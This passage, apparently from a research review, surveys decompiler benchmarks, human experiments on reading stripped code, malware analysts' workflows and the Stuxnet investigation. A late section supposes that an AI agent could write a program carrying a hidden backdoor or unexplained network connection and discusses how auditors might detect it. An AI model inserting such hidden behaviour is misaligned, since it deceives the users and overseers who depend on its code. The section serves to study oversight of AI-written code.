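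Names are harder to recover than behavior because nothing in a stripped binary determines them. Won and colleagues gave seven open models disassembled and decompiled functions for four kinds of processor, with all names replaced by placeholders. From decompiled code for 64-bit PC processors, the best F1 score for function names was 0.16. For variable names, it was 0.21 without optimization and below 0.07 with it. No model scored above 0.06 for types on any processor, although types should in theory be easier to recover than names. Many types in real programs are records that a developer defined, and an exact match requires the developer's name for them.

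These scores understate what current tools can do. The models dated from 2023 to 2025, had 13 to 15 billion parameters, and could read only about 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) at a time. The benchmark also hid the names of library functions such as `printf`, which often survive in real binaries. But the models did no better on software from real devices, where their scores for function names and types were close to zero.

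A name with a low score may still be helpful. Won and colleagues cite a finding that two developers choose the same name for the same function only 6.9% of the time. Counting synonyms as correct helps, but `verify` could be a useful substitute for `login` without being a synonym. Scores also depend on the test set. AsmDepictor, a tool for recovering function names, scored 0.715 on its developers' data and 0.05 in another group's comparison.

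### What the answer key leaves out

Most of these scores measure how closely a decompiler's output matches the original source. *SoK* warns that this comparison becomes less meaningful the more a compiler optimizes the program. After inlining, a function in the source may have no counterpart in the binary, and a decompiler that correctly leaves it out gets a lower score. Even in `check_login`, optimization left only one read of `msg->length`, so an accurate decompiler prints only that read, and its output is less similar to the source. The review suggests that compilers should instead record a readable version of the optimized program for researchers to use as the reference.

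Other labels also stand in for what researchers want to know. Experts have checked few malware samples, so many datasets take their labels from antivirus products. *SoK* cites a study that found about 40% noise in one widely used set of malware families. Near-copies of a function can also appear in both the training and test data, so a model may score well by memorizing code. Studies often use the same test programs, too. Coreutils, a collection of basic command-line tools, accounts for 19% of the software packages that the reviewed studies report using, and two compilers account for about 88% of the compilers they report.

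According to *SoK*, a summary that preserves a program's meaning can score zero on BLEU-4, which counts shared runs of four words. R2I rates decompilers relative to one another, so a decompiler's score depends on which others are included. LLM4Decompile scored 74.4 on HumanEval in the comparison above and 54.6 in another table of the same paper, with different competitors. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) uses language models to judge readability, but their judgments are also only a substitute for a person's.

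Similarity to the source is an unreliable sign that code is easy to understand. Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying and Assessing Code Understandability in Java Decompilation*, compared 429 sets of source files from 14 Java projects with the output of three decompilers. A notable share of the decompiled code was much harder to understand than the source, but some was much easier. Cognitive Complexity, an existing measure that adds points for features such as nested code, missed many of these differences. Perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to a language model, did worse. The team then added six rules to Cognitive Complexity. The extended measure reached an F1 score of 0.86 on new examples, so it largely agrees with the team's own classification.

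The 33 developers and researchers who answered the survey rated understandability (8.3 out of 10) almost as important as correctness (8.5). They also reported encountering hard-to-understand code more often than outright failures. With so few replies to 805 invitations, the survey may overrepresent people with strong views on decompilers.

None of these scores measures whether the output helps an analyst understand the program. Burk and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no metric could describe how well a reverse engineer understands a function, and Dramko and colleagues did not determine which of their 52 kinds of problem slow analysts down most. An analyst might need a few extra seconds to read output A of `is_locked`, but would then know when the device locks an account. Output B is easier to read but would lead the analyst to the wrong answer. Researchers have to ask people questions about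 the program and check their answers to find out which kinds of output help. Similarity scores have been poor predictors of how well people do.

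## Experiments on people reading code without its source

Few researchers have tested how well people understand a program without its source. Zhang, De Sutter and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Studies on Adversarial Reverse Engineering with Students*, note that only 21 of the 571 papers in an earlier survey on software protection included human participants. Their own search of the wider reverse-engineering literature found 31 separate studies, some of which are interviews.

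The main experiments vary the decompiler, the reader's experience, or the names in the code. None of those described here gave one group a stripped binary and another group its source, then asked both the same questions. The effect of missing source on a reader's understanding therefore has to be inferred from partial comparisons.

### Malware functions from three decompilers

In *Helping Johnny To Analyze Malware* (2016), Yakdan, Dechand and colleagues compared the Hex-Rays decompiler with two of their own. Dream produces code without `goto` statements. Dream++, a later version, also simplifies expressions, drops redundant variables and names some variables after their use, such as `i` for a loop counter.

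Three malware analysts from outside the team supplied functions they had needed to understand in their own work. The team used six, including one that decrypts the main component of Stuxnet and one that generates internet addresses for the Simda malware. The participants were 21 students who had taken a malware course and nine professional analysts. Each participant worked on all six functions, reading two in the output of each decompiler, and answered questions about what the functions did. The team counted a task as solved if the answers scored above 70%.

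| Decompiler | Solved by students | Students' average score | Solved by professionals | Professionals' average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex-Rays | 11 of 42 (26%) | 37.9% | 9 of 18 (50%) | 61.4% |
| Dream | 16 of 42 (38%) | 50.8% | 15 of 18 (83%) | 79.2% |
| Dream++ | 30 of 42 (71%) | 70.2% | 15 of 18 (83%) | 84.7% |

Students solved 2.7 times as many tasks with Dream++ as with Hex-Rays, and professionals solved 1.7 times as many. The Simda function, which builds a web address by alternating consonants and vowels, illustrates why. It has to check whether a counter is even. Dream++ prints this check as `i % 2 == 0`, while Hex-Rays spreads it over several lines of address arithmetic and bit masks. Four of six students solved this task with Dream++, and one of seven did with Hex-Rays.

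With Hex-Rays, students did best on a function that downloads a file, checks its type and saves it. Four of seven solved it. It may have been easier because such a function has to call Windows for most of its work, and the names of those calls usually survive compilation.

*A Qualitative Evaluation of Reverse Engineering Tool Usability* (Mattei, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2022) cites this experiment as finding that a small decompiled program of 150 lines took an average of about 39 minutes to analyze. The time matches the results for students using Hex-Rays. Among those who solved a task, the median time ranged from 19 to 57 minutes depending on the function, and the six medians average 39. The same calculation gives 22 minutes for Dream++, so a solution took about 1.7 times as long with Hex-Rays. Zhang and colleagues list the functions as 12 to 69 lines long, which is shorter than the 150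 lines cited.

The 39-minute figure is unreliable, though, because it leaves out everyone who failed or gave up, and for three of the six functions it is based on a single student. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, students needed about two and a half hours per solved task with Hex-Rays and half an hour with Dream++.

The people who graded the answers had built Dream++ and could tell which decompiler each participant had used. Only nine of the 31 professionals invited finished, and they may have been unusually keen or able. The difference between decompilers was statistically significant for the students but not for the professionals. Hex-Rays has changed since the 2015 version used in the test. Still, all three decompilers started from the same binaries, so the experiment is good evidence that presentation alone can determine whether a reader understands a function.

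### What experienced readers leave unread

In *RE-Mind*, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2022) studied how people read disassembly without a decompiler. They recruited students who had taken binary analysis courses and players from leading capture-the-flag teams, which compete to solve security puzzles. Seventy-two people solved both test programs.

The team compiled the two programs from 146 and 207 lines of C, stripped them, and included functions unrelated to the solution. Each program prints "Success!!" under one condition, which participants had to find without running the program. The first is a small server that prints the message on its third connection. The second takes a list of numbers and a letter, and prints the message if the letter is `s` and the list is sorted and has at least four numbers.

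To record what people read, the team built a website that looked like an ordinary disassembler but blurred all the code except the basic block under the mouse pointer. A basic block is a run of instructions with no jumps into or out of the middle. The site logged the time of every move to a new block, as well as every comment and name change. The team discarded views shorter than half a second, since the pointer often crosses one block on the way to another. The recordings cover 16,325 minutes of work.

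The team defined experts partly by speed, classing as a novice anyone slower than the slowest person who reported reverse engineering binaries "often" or "usually". That person needed 172 minutes to solve both programs. The 33 experts averaged 92 minutes and the 39 novices averaged 340, or 3.7 times as long. Grouping people by self-reported habits alone gives a fairer comparison and a similar ratio. People in the least practiced of four categories averaged 301 minutes, and those who chose "often" averaged 86. The three people in the most practiced category averaged 40.

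Experts saved time by reading less of the code. Their first look at a block lasted about a second and a half, slightly longer than novices'. The two programs had 155 blocks in total, 94 of which mattered to the solution. The median expert never opened 24 of the blocks, while the median novice skipped six. Experts dismissed another 22% of blocks after a single glance of under two seconds, compared with 7% for novices. Novices also returned to blocks more often, averaging 4,326 visits against the experts' 1,368.

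The length of a block was only weakly related to the time people spent on it. Mantovani's team found 20 blocks that slowed several novices but no experts, and 16 of them had fewer than six instructions. Many contained an uncommon instruction or required the reader to work out how a data structure was laid out in memory. Whether people started from the beginning of the program or worked backwards from the success message had no significant effect on their time. Neither did the number of names they changed, although renaming may matter more in larger programs.

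These results show that people can recover the behavior of a small stripped program from disassembly alone. The experts covered the equivalent of about 230 lines of C an hour. That rate should not be used for a security audit, because the participants knew what they were looking for and could ignore any code that did not lead to it. Someone checking for a backdoor does not know in advance which code to ignore. In the `check_login` example, the backdoor is one extra comparison and a jump, which a reader could easily dismiss in two seconds as normal password handling.

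The experiment also cannot give a success rate, because the analysis excludes another 23 people who responded to the invitation but did not complete both programs. The blurring probably slowed all participants down, because they had to move the mouse to see a neighboring block.

### Telling malicious programs from harmless ones

*Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (Aonzo, Han and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing how well people judge a program's purpose. In its game, 72 novices and 38 experts had an hour to decide whether each of 20 Windows programs was malicious, and 11 were. The players saw no code, only reports from a sandbox, an isolated system that runs a suspicious file and logs what it does.

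Each report started blank. Players could open up to 15 categories of information, such as network traffic, files read and written, or the text strings in the program. A correct answer earned up to 20 points, minus one for each opened category that contained anything, so players had a reason to open only what they thought would help.

Experts classified 16.1 of the 20 programs correctly on average, and novices 13.7. Experts finished in 29 minutes and novices in 44. Experts were therefore right about 1.2 times as often and gave about 1.8 times as many correct answers per hour. Random guessing would get ten right on average. If players guessed whenever they did not know, experts knew about 12 of the answers on average and novices about seven.

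Both experts and novices misjudged harmless programs more often than malicious ones. On average, experts wrongly flagged 2.3 of the nine harmless programs (about 26%) and missed 1.7 of the 11 malicious ones (15%). For novices, the rates were roughly 40% and 25%. A single suspicious action can be enough to judge a program malicious, but an analyst has to rule out every sign of malice to judge it harmless. Experts opened more categories for harmless programs, which is consistent with their understanding this.

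More than 60% of experts got the same three programs wrong. One was malware that infects other files. Another was a component of the game *Fallout 4*, and games often protect their code with the same methods as malware. The third was a tool the team had written to open websites when the user presses certain keys. To do that, it has to intercept keystrokes with a technique that some keyloggers also use. The sandbox recorded this behavior correctly, but most experts misjudged its purpose.

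Antivirus results could also mislead players. The team showed these results for four programs, including five false detections for a harmless disk-usage viewer. The viewer reads many files, as ransomware does, but its report showed that it never wrote to any. Among players who looked at the antivirus results, 23 of 28 experts classified the viewer correctly, but only 20 of 61 novices did. When a spyware program had no detections, all 28 experts who checked the results still recognized it, as did 49 of 61 novices.

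Players were not good at recognizing their own mistakes. After the game, each reported how many answers they had been unsure about. About half of each group had made more mistakes than this number, including one expert who made seven mistakes but was unsure about only three answers. An audit could miss such mistakes, because a reviewer would normally send only the doubtful cases to someone else.

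The team also trained two machine-learning classifiers on 21,944 other reports. The classifiers did about as well as the average expert when they could use everything in a report except the antivirus information, but worse than chance when they could use only the categories that experts had chosen to open. They relied heavily on fixed properties of the file, such as its embedded icons and menus, which people hardly ever looked at, preferring records of what the program did. So a classifier can match an expert's score without giving a reviewer the kind of evidence they would use to check its verdict.

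The 26% false positive rate is not a reliable estimate for everyday work. The team chose the programs partly for their difficulty, and the scoring discouraged players from being thorough. But the team also made sure that every report contained enough evidence for a correct answer, which analysts can't count on in practice.

### Taking the names away

Compiled Java normally keeps the names of classes, methods and fields, so it can be used to measure how much names help people understand code. Ccecato, Di Penta and colleagues (2013), in *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency*, ran five experiments with a total of 74 students. The students worked on decompiled code for a car-racing game and a chat program, each 1,000 to 1,300 lines long, and could run the programs and use a debugger.

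For each program, each student had to answer two questions and make two changes. One question about the game was how wide, in pixels, the entrance to the refueling area was. One of the changes was to stop the car from using up fuel.

The team obfuscated the programs in two ways. One replaced every name with a random one, which does to Java roughly what stripping does to a C program. The other added opaque predicates, which are conditions that always come out the same way but look as if they might not. The branch that never runs contains junk code, and this tripled the length of each program. Three of the experiments compared obfuscated code with clear code:

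| Obfuscation and participants | Task | Correct with clear code | Correct with obfuscated code | Minutes per correct task, clear and obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random names, 10 master's students | Questions | 11 of 18 | 8 of 20 | 7.4 and 19.0 |
| | Changes | 15 of 18 | 8 of 20 | 11.4 and 14.8 |
| Random names, 22 PhD students | Questions | 23 of 38 | 27 of 44 | 4.8 and 12.5 |
| | Changes | 33 of 38 | 24 of 40 | 4.5 and 9.9 |
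| Opaque predicates, 16 master's students | Questions | 20 of 32 | 19 of 28 | 4.2 and 5.2 |
| | Changes | 21 of 32 | 22 of 28 | 5.6 and 8.6 |

Without meaningful names, students took about 2.6 times as long to answer a question correctly. Master's and PhD students together answered 55% of questions correctly instead of 61%, a difference that could easily be chance. Their success rate at changing the code fell more, from 86% to 53%, and a correct change took 1.3 times as long for the master's students and 2.2 times as long for the PhD students. The students correctly completed between 2.5 and 4 times fewer tasks per minute.

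Opaque predicates, which tripled the size of the code, hindered students much less than random names did. Students took about 50% longer to make a correct change, but their success rate did not fall. A debugger shows which branches run, so a reader can soon learn to ignore the rest, but running a program does not recover the original names. In the two experiments that compared the obfuscations directly, most differences were too small to be conclusive. The clearest difference was among bachelor's students, who needed 33 minutes per correct answer with random names and 18 with opaque predicates.

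The experiment used a mild form of the second obfuscation, opaque predicates. The available tools for adding them to compiled Java made decompilers fail, so the team added them to the source instead. An analyst facing a commercial obfuscator would often have to deal with a broken decompilation as well.

Students answered questions about clear code faster in their second session, but hardly improved with obfuscated code. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar result from Hänsch and colleagues (2018), who found that experienced programmers did much better than beginners on clear code, but that obfuscation narrowed the gap considerably. Much of what programmers learn from ordinary code may be how to recognize familiar names and patterns, which helps little once those are gone.

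Changing how a program stores its data can also slow people down. Viticchié, Regano and colleagues (2017) tested VarMerge, an obfuscation that combines several variables into one, on two small C programs. VarMerge cut the number of successful attacks per unit of time by a factor of six, according to *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques*. Only about 15 people took part, so the exact factor is uncertain.

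### Meaningful names in ordinary source code

Experiments with ordinary source code find smaller effects. In *Influence of Identifier Length and Semantics on the Comprehensibility of Source Code*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt gave programmers short pieces of code in which the names were words, abbreviations or single letters. The programmers found defects faster when the names were words. They were professional C# developers who took part online, according to *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022).

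In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, Schankin, Berger, Holt and colleagues asked 88 Java developers to find mistakes in code with either short names or longer, more descriptive ones. Developers found logic errors about 14% faster with the descriptive names. The names did not speed up finding syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, which a reader can spot without understanding the program. The benefit appeared only among more experienced developers.

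The 14% gain is much smaller than the 2.6-fold difference in the Java obfuscation experiments, but the two results are compatible. Schankin's team compared good names with less informative ones in a short snippet, whereas Ceccato's team removed every useful name from a program of over 1,000 lines. Someone reading a snippet already has the relevant code in view, but in a whole program they first have to find it, and class and method names are the obvious place to start. An analyst with a stripped binary also has to search a whole program without useful names.

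Even a single letter can carry meaning, according to *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024), so source code with short names still gives a reader more information than a stripped binary does. Readers can adapt to poor names to some extent. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names* (2021) describes experiments in which developers worked more methodically when names were abbreviated, and seldom expanded them.

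A misleading name can be worse than a meaningless one. *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?* (2021) cites work by Avidan and Feitelson showing that some names in real programs are so misleading that readers would do better with consecutive letters of the alphabet. Any tool that guesses names for decompiled code carries this risk. If it wrongly labels `FUN_00101190` as `compare_text`, an analyst may never read the function's code, whereas the original name, made from an address, doesn't indicate what the function does.

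### Small samples, students and short tasks

These experiments are small, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. The professionals who used Hex-Rays in the malware study solved nine of 18 tasks. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 26% to 74%, assuming the attempts were independent. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each of the nine people made two attempts. Burk and colleagues described earlier studies of reverse engineers as small and often dependent on subjective measures.

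Researchers usually recruit students because they are easy to find. Zhang and colleagues counted 13 experiments with bachelor's or master's students. In at least ten of these, the researchers recruited at their own institutions. Only four of the 13 also included more experienced reverse engineers. Most papers give too little detail about the students' training to judge how they compare with professionals.

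The malware study gives reason to doubt some researchers' argument that using students matters less for comparisons. They argue that if equally skilled students work on clear and obfuscated code, the ratio between their results might hold for professionals too. In the malware study, switching from Hex-Rays to Dream++ multiplied the number of solved tasks by 2.7 for students but by 1.7 for professionals, who had probably learned to cope with Hex-Rays. The students' ratio would overstate how much professionals gain from more readable output, and the students' 26% success rate would understate what professionals can do without it.

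Experiments with short tasks overstate how well analysts do in practice. Only nine of the experiments in the review took participants more than four hours, and only two took more than a day. Most of the programs were tiny. Real reverse engineering can take many months, as it did when analysts worked out how Skype operated. Participants who are given a 50-line function don't have to find it among thousands of others. They also know that there is something to find, which an auditor does not.

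Obfuscation in these studies also tends to be light. Experiments with students typically apply one simple technique, whereas commercial products combine several. In seven of the nine experiments with obfuscated programs, the students received source code or decompiled code instead of a binary. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about programs whose developers made a serious effort to hide something.

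The studies also measure different things, so their ratios cannot simply be multiplied. Yakdan's team graded written answers, Mantovani's measured how long successful participants took, and Ceccato's counted both correct and incorrect work. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) warns that such choices have side effects, some of which even good papers often overlook.

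Zhang and colleagues know of only one experiment, published by Ceccato and colleagues in 2019, in which professionals attacked protected binaries for long enough to use their full skills. Companies hired security testers for a month to break into programs of up to 338,000 lines, and the testers described their methods in written reports. The companies allowed no screen recording or structured questionnaires because they feared that adversaries could exploit details of their experts' skills and methods if these became public. They could also veto the publication of details, which left 11 gaps in the paper.

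## How malware analysts work out what a program is for

Malware analysts regularly have to work out what a program is for, usually without any source code. Yong Wong (2024), in *Understanding Malware Analysts' Workflows to Narrow the Gap Between Research and Practice*, describes their aim as understanding the malware's intent and its impact on the systems it targets. Unlike participants in a code-reading experiment, who get a short program and a question with a known answer, analysts get a file that could be anything and have to decide how much to find out about it.

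Most of what researchers know about this work comes from asking analysts. Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, watched 16 experienced reverse engineers repeat a recent analysis and explain their decisions. Five chose to repeat an analysis of malware. Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021), in *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*, interviewed 21 malware analysts from 18 companies. Botacin (2024), in *What do malware analysts want from academia?*, surveyed 21 professionals about their methods and the tools they lacked.

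An imaginary case helps show how the steps they describe fit together. An employee of a shipping company opens an email attachment called `invoice.exe`. Nothing seems to happen, and the company's security team sends the file to an analyst.

### Triage

The analyst first checks whether anyone has seen the file before. A typical antivirus company collects more than 350,000 suspicious programs a day, according to Aonzo and colleagues, so people can study only a tiny fraction. Automated tools calculate a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and extract text such as internet addresses. They compare both with indicators of compromise, the traces that analysts have recorded from earlier attacks. Analysts also write rules to recognize malware families, groups of programs that attack in similar ways.

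If `invoice.exe` matches a family known for stealing bank passwords, the analyst learns its probable behavior, design and purpose without reading any code. This knowledge comes from earlier analyses, so its reliability depends on their quality and on the accuracy of the match. The analyst can often stop there, once the security team has blocked the file and the addresses it uses. In a 2021 interview study by Yong Wong and colleagues, ten of the analysts gave priority to newer malware, and one explained that most malware is in use for only hours or days.

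Fourteen of the 21 analysts, though, described recognizing a relative of a known program as a challenge. In Botacin's survey, 11 of 21 analysts said they very often received variants of malware they had already analyzed, which better triage could have filtered out. Only two of 20 said so when he repeated the survey with people recruited online, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

### Running the file in a sandbox

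If `invoice.exe` matches nothing, the analyst will probably run it in a sandbox and record what it does. Fifteen of the 21 analysts in the 2021 study usually let a program run for less than five minutes, because machines are scarce and a short run limits the harm it can do. Seventeen saw value in letting malware connect to the real internet, with precautions. Two avoided this because the attackers might notice the investigation.

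The sandbox record shows how `invoice.exe` behaves. It copies itself to a folder from which Windows starts programs automatically, then contacts an unfamiliar server every minute. An ordinary update checker might do the same. *Sandbox scores are not an antivirus replacement* (2024), an article from the antivirus company G DATA, recommends calling such actions "interesting indicators" instead of "malware behavior" because legitimate programs perform them too. To interpret the record, an analyst has to know what normal software does.

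Experience seems to help more with interpreting evidence than with choosing it. In the malware classification game run by Aonzo and colleagues, experts and novices mostly opened the same categories of information: network traffic, antivirus labels, processes, file operations and the program's digital signature. But experts averaged 11 seconds on each new piece of information, while novices averaged 20.

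An analyst who only needs a rule for detecting the file can often stop here. One of Botacin's respondents said that public sandboxes "work for detection but not for response". To respond to an infection, the security team needs to know how the program works and what it may have taken. None of the 21 respondents relied on fully automated analysis, and ten said their work was mostly manual.

A sandbox records only what a program does on one machine during one run. Some malware stays inactive unless the computer is set to a certain language or time zone, and some steals only particular kinds of file. These conditions can be clues to purpose, but the analyst has to discover them first. For example, a program that runs only on computers set to Portuguese is probably aimed at Portuguese speakers.

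Botacin used earlier research to piece together a general workflow in which analysts compare several runs of a sample and stop when the results are consistent. In his survey, only five of 21 analysts always ran a sample more than once. Even consistent results are weak evidence that a program has no hidden behavior, because one that waits for a certain date will behave the same way in every run before then.

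### Unpacking and other defenses

The analyst opens `invoice.exe` in a disassembler and finds almost no readable text, which suggests that it is packed. Analysts usually let such a program unpack itself in memory and then save the result. One analyst in the 2021 study called this "much easier" than working out the encryption by hand.

Unpacking alone yields little evidence of purpose, because harmless programs also use packing. Three participants in the 2021 study complained that they learned nothing useful about the malware from the effort. Unpacking does make the program's text and its calls to Windows readable, so the analyst can check again for known families. If the program matches one, the work may end here.

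The result of unpacking is easy to check. G DATA's *Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis* (2026) points out that an analyst can run an unpacking script on the sample and see what comes out. No similar test exists for a claim about what the program's author wanted.

Malware authors use many other methods to slow analysts down. For *Comparing Malware Evasion Theory with Practice*, Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts from 15 companies about these methods. Nine named obfuscation as the most challenging, and six named code written so that disassemblers misread it. Three chose defenses against debuggers, tools that let an analyst pause a running program and inspect or change its memory. Only two chose sandbox evasion, in which a program hides its behavior when it detects a test environment.

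Experts can respond by making the test machine look more like a real victim's, using a debugger to get past the program's checks, or running only the part that interests them. They can also give up on running the program and read it. All of this takes time, especially when an analyst has to find and deal with many checks one by one. One expert would sometimes guess at a different setting and spend two minutes on another run to avoid two more hours of reading.

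Botacin asked his respondents to estimate how often they struggled with three of the hardest tasks. The table gives their average estimate for each task, as a share of samples.

| Task | Struggled for lack of skill | Struggled for lack of time |
|---|---|---|
| Unpacking | 32% | 26% |
| Finding triggers | 45% | 56% |
| Removing other obfuscation | 23% | 26% |

These analysts had the most trouble finding triggers, such as the comparison with `svc-7731` in `check_login`, and this is also the task that matters most in a search for backdoors. More experience would not solve the whole problem, because 17 of the 21 analysts lacked time for at least one of the three tasks in more than half of their samples.

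### Targeted reading

If the unpacked program is still unfamiliar, the analyst has to read some of it. Votipka and colleagues divide this work into three phases. Reverse engineers start with an overview, and 15 of the 16 in the study began by listing the program's text strings and its calls to the operating system. They then scan the functions that look relevant. When a specific question comes up, they try to answer it with a focused experiment, usually by running the program under chosen conditions. They use the answer to decide what to scan next, and repeat the last two phases until they reach their goal.

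While scanning code, analysts look for familiar patterns. One analyst found the web addresses of Microsoft, Google and Bing, followed by code that tried to connect to each. He recognized this as a check for an internet connection because he had seen malware do it before. Another analyst suspected that some code was Blowfish, a published encryption method. He compared it with an open-source version, then ran both on a file of zeros to see whether the malware's author had modified the method.

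In both cases, the analysts worked out what the code was meant to achieve, not just what it did, by comparing it with things they already knew. Fifteen of the 16 participants drew on similar past cases. When experience didn't help, they used simple rules. One participant started with the largest functions, and another avoided any function called from 100 places because it was probably a routine error check.

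The researchers never saw anyone read more than 50 lines of code line by line. Selective reading is an efficient way to find out which server `invoice.exe` contacts or which files it collects, but an analyst could miss a backdoor in an error check they skipped.

Analysts stop reading when they have answered their question or run out of time. Participants in the 2021 study typically handled 5 to 20 samples a week. That would allow two to eight hours per sample if they did nothing else, but only three of Botacin's 21 respondents worked on malware full time. In G DATA's 2026 article, the analyst needed about six hours to analyze one difficult sample and write a script to decrypt similar ones.

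Some programs are too large for anyone to analyze completely. The same analyst sometimes receives software with thousands of interacting files and has to stop before finishing. The analyst had studied one application of ten thousand files in detail, and a year later an AI model found a leftover file path in it that contained a project name. Such a name can hint at a program's origin, but the analyst had had little chance of finding it.

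### The report and the evidence outside the code

Nineteen of Botacin's 21 respondents produced written reports, and 12 wrote detection rules. A report on `invoice.exe` would describe which addresses the program contacts, how it survives a restart, and what it can do, such as recording keystrokes or taking screenshots. These findings cover the program's behavior and design but do not explain why someone sent it to a shipping company.

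Many malware analysts never need to work out what a program is for. In a 2021 study, Yong Wong and colleagues classified the main objectives of 20 of the 21 analysts they interviewed. Thirteen wanted to block files, extract malicious behavior, label malware families or write reports. Only the other seven tried to understand the attackers' strategies and intentions, by comparing many attacks.

Much of the evidence malware analysts use comes from outside the program. Some work out how the malware communicates with the attackers' server, then use that to collect new malicious files or information about targets from the server. Three of the seven followed malware for months to learn about the attackers' motives and tactics. Other teams combine the findings in a database and look for links between incidents, which may belong to a single campaign.

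In the imaginary case, the analyst might discover that the same server has sent programs to four other shipping companies, and that the latest version searches for cargo schedules. That would suggest the attackers want information about shipments. The analyst could not have learned this from the original `invoice.exe`, even with a perfect decompiler.

Two programs that Aonzo and colleagues used in their game show why outside evidence matters. TeamViewer and NanoCore both let someone control a computer remotely, but the team classed TeamViewer as harmless and NanoCore as malware. Remote control is an intrusion only if the computer's owner hasn't agreed to it, and the code may be much the same either way.

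Analysts don't always have this evidence. Seven of Botacin's respondents worked with samples of unknown origin. One respondent said that context matters for responding to incidents and studying attackers, but not for writing detection rules. Another thought it more important to study the attackers and their servers than to analyze a sample completely.

### What the interviews leave out

None of these studies measured how often analysts reach the right conclusion. The researchers did not compare analysts' reports with the malware's source code or its author's account. The closest measurement is the experts' score of about 80% in the classification game, where players decided whether a program was malicious but did not have to describe an attacker's aims.

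People may also describe their own work inaccurately. Experts do many things automatically and forget to mention them, and employers forbid them to discuss some of their methods. Votipka and colleagues reduced this problem by asking participants to demonstrate their work. But participants chose a program they had already analyzed, often over days or weeks, and repeated the process in a session of about 70 minutes. That probably made the work look more orderly than it had been. Three used practice puzzles because their real work was confidential.

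All the participants were volunteers, and they may have been more confident or more interested in research than their colleagues. A low count in the interviews may also mean only that few people thought to mention something. The studies are therefore better evidence of which methods analysts use than of how common or successful each method is.

### Auditing a program that an AI agent has just written

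Malware analysts rely on several aids that would be weaker or missing for a new program written by an AI agent. Triage would rarely help, because a program written for a single task belongs to no known malware family. Lists of indicators come from past attacks, so they would reveal a new backdoor only if it reused something from those attacks, such as a server address.

The auditor's question would also be harder to answer. An analyst can stop reading `invoice.exe` after finding one clearly malicious action, but an auditor can approve a program only after ruling out every malicious action. Deciding whether the program is malicious would not be enough, because even a harmless program may be unacceptable if it doesn't do what the user asked for.

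Malware analysts also learn about a program's purpose from evidence outside the code, such as its victims and the servers behind it. A program that an agent wrote and nobody has used yet has no victims, but an auditor would normally have the request it was supposed to fulfill, which malware analysts almost never see. If someone asked for an invoice viewer and the agent's program contacts an unknown server every minute, the mismatch is a reason to investigate, even if the code is unreadable. Records of what the agent did while writing the program could also help explain it, if they are complete and the agent could not alter them.

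An organization that uses many copies of an agent could also compare the programs they write, much as analysts connect separate attacks to a single campaign. If the same unexplained network connection appeared in programs written for unrelated tasks, it would probably not be a coincidence. But the copies would have the same training, so they could all have made the same innocent mistake.

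## Cases in which analysts had to explain unknown code

Interviews show how analysts work, but not how often they succeed or how long it takes them. Published investigations give some idea of how long it takes, because the investigators dated each finding and some returned years later to fill in what they had missed. In most of these cases, analysts could not establish the code's purpose just by reading it.

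### Stuxnet: known behavior, unknown target

VirusBlokAda, a security company in Belarus, reported the Stuxnet worm on June 17, 2010. The security company Symantec started work on it on July 13. According to Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010), people first took Stuxnet for a spying tool that stole design documents from power plants and pipelines. By August 6, Symantec had explained how Stuxnet hides code on programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery. This suggested that the aim was sabotage.

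By the end of September, after 11 weeks, Symantec's team had read all the controller code but still didn't know its target. The code set certain addresses to certain numbers, but the team couldn't tell from it whether an address belonged to "a pump, a centrifuge, a conveyor belt". Symantec publicly asked for help from people who had programmed large control systems in several industries.

A Dutch expert in Profibus, a network standard for industrial devices, responded with tips. In November, Symantec announced that Stuxnet was looking for frequency converter drives, which control the speed of electric motors. Stuxnet searches a controller's configuration for two numbers, `7050h` and `9500h`, and attacks only if it finds them at least 33 times in total. The organization behind Profibus assigns such a number to each type of device, and Symantec traced these two to drives made by Fararo Paya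 in Tehran and Vacon in Finland.

The design then made sense. Stuxnet waits about 13 days while the motors run at 807 to 1,210 Hz, then briefly raises the frequency to 1,410 Hz. About 27 days later it drops the frequency to 2 Hz, then raises it to 1,064 Hz. During each attack it replays earlier readings, so the operators see nothing unusual.

Working out Stuxnet's design had taken about four months, and its purpose was still uncertain. Symantec noted that the US restricts exports of efficient drives that run above 600 Hz because they can be used to enrich uranium, but it also asked readers what else might run at such speeds. The Institute for Science and International Security, which studies nuclear programs, thought Stuxnet could destroy Iranian centrifuges but wanted more confirmation of the target. Langner, whose team analyzed Stuxnet for three years, recalls that for months nobody wanted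 to believe the target was Iran's nuclear program.

Some of the best evidence about Stuxnet's purpose came from how it spread. Each copy recorded the computers it had passed through. Using 3,280 samples, Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to five organizations, all with a presence in Iran.

A second attack routine took much longer to explain because it was unfinished and lacked the block of data specifying what it should do to the machinery. In February 2011 Symantec could say only that the routine expected six groups of 164 devices, possibly centrifuges. Analysts worked out its purpose two years later from an older version of the worm in which the routine was complete. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, explains that the routine closes valves in the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It looks for device labels such as `PVA21-8-160`, in which `A21` follows the naming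 of equipment at Natanz.

Even this doesn't explain why anyone wanted to damage the plant. According to Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the United States and Israel created Stuxnet to slow enrichment and bring Iran back to negotiations.

### The Duqu framework: a confident mistake

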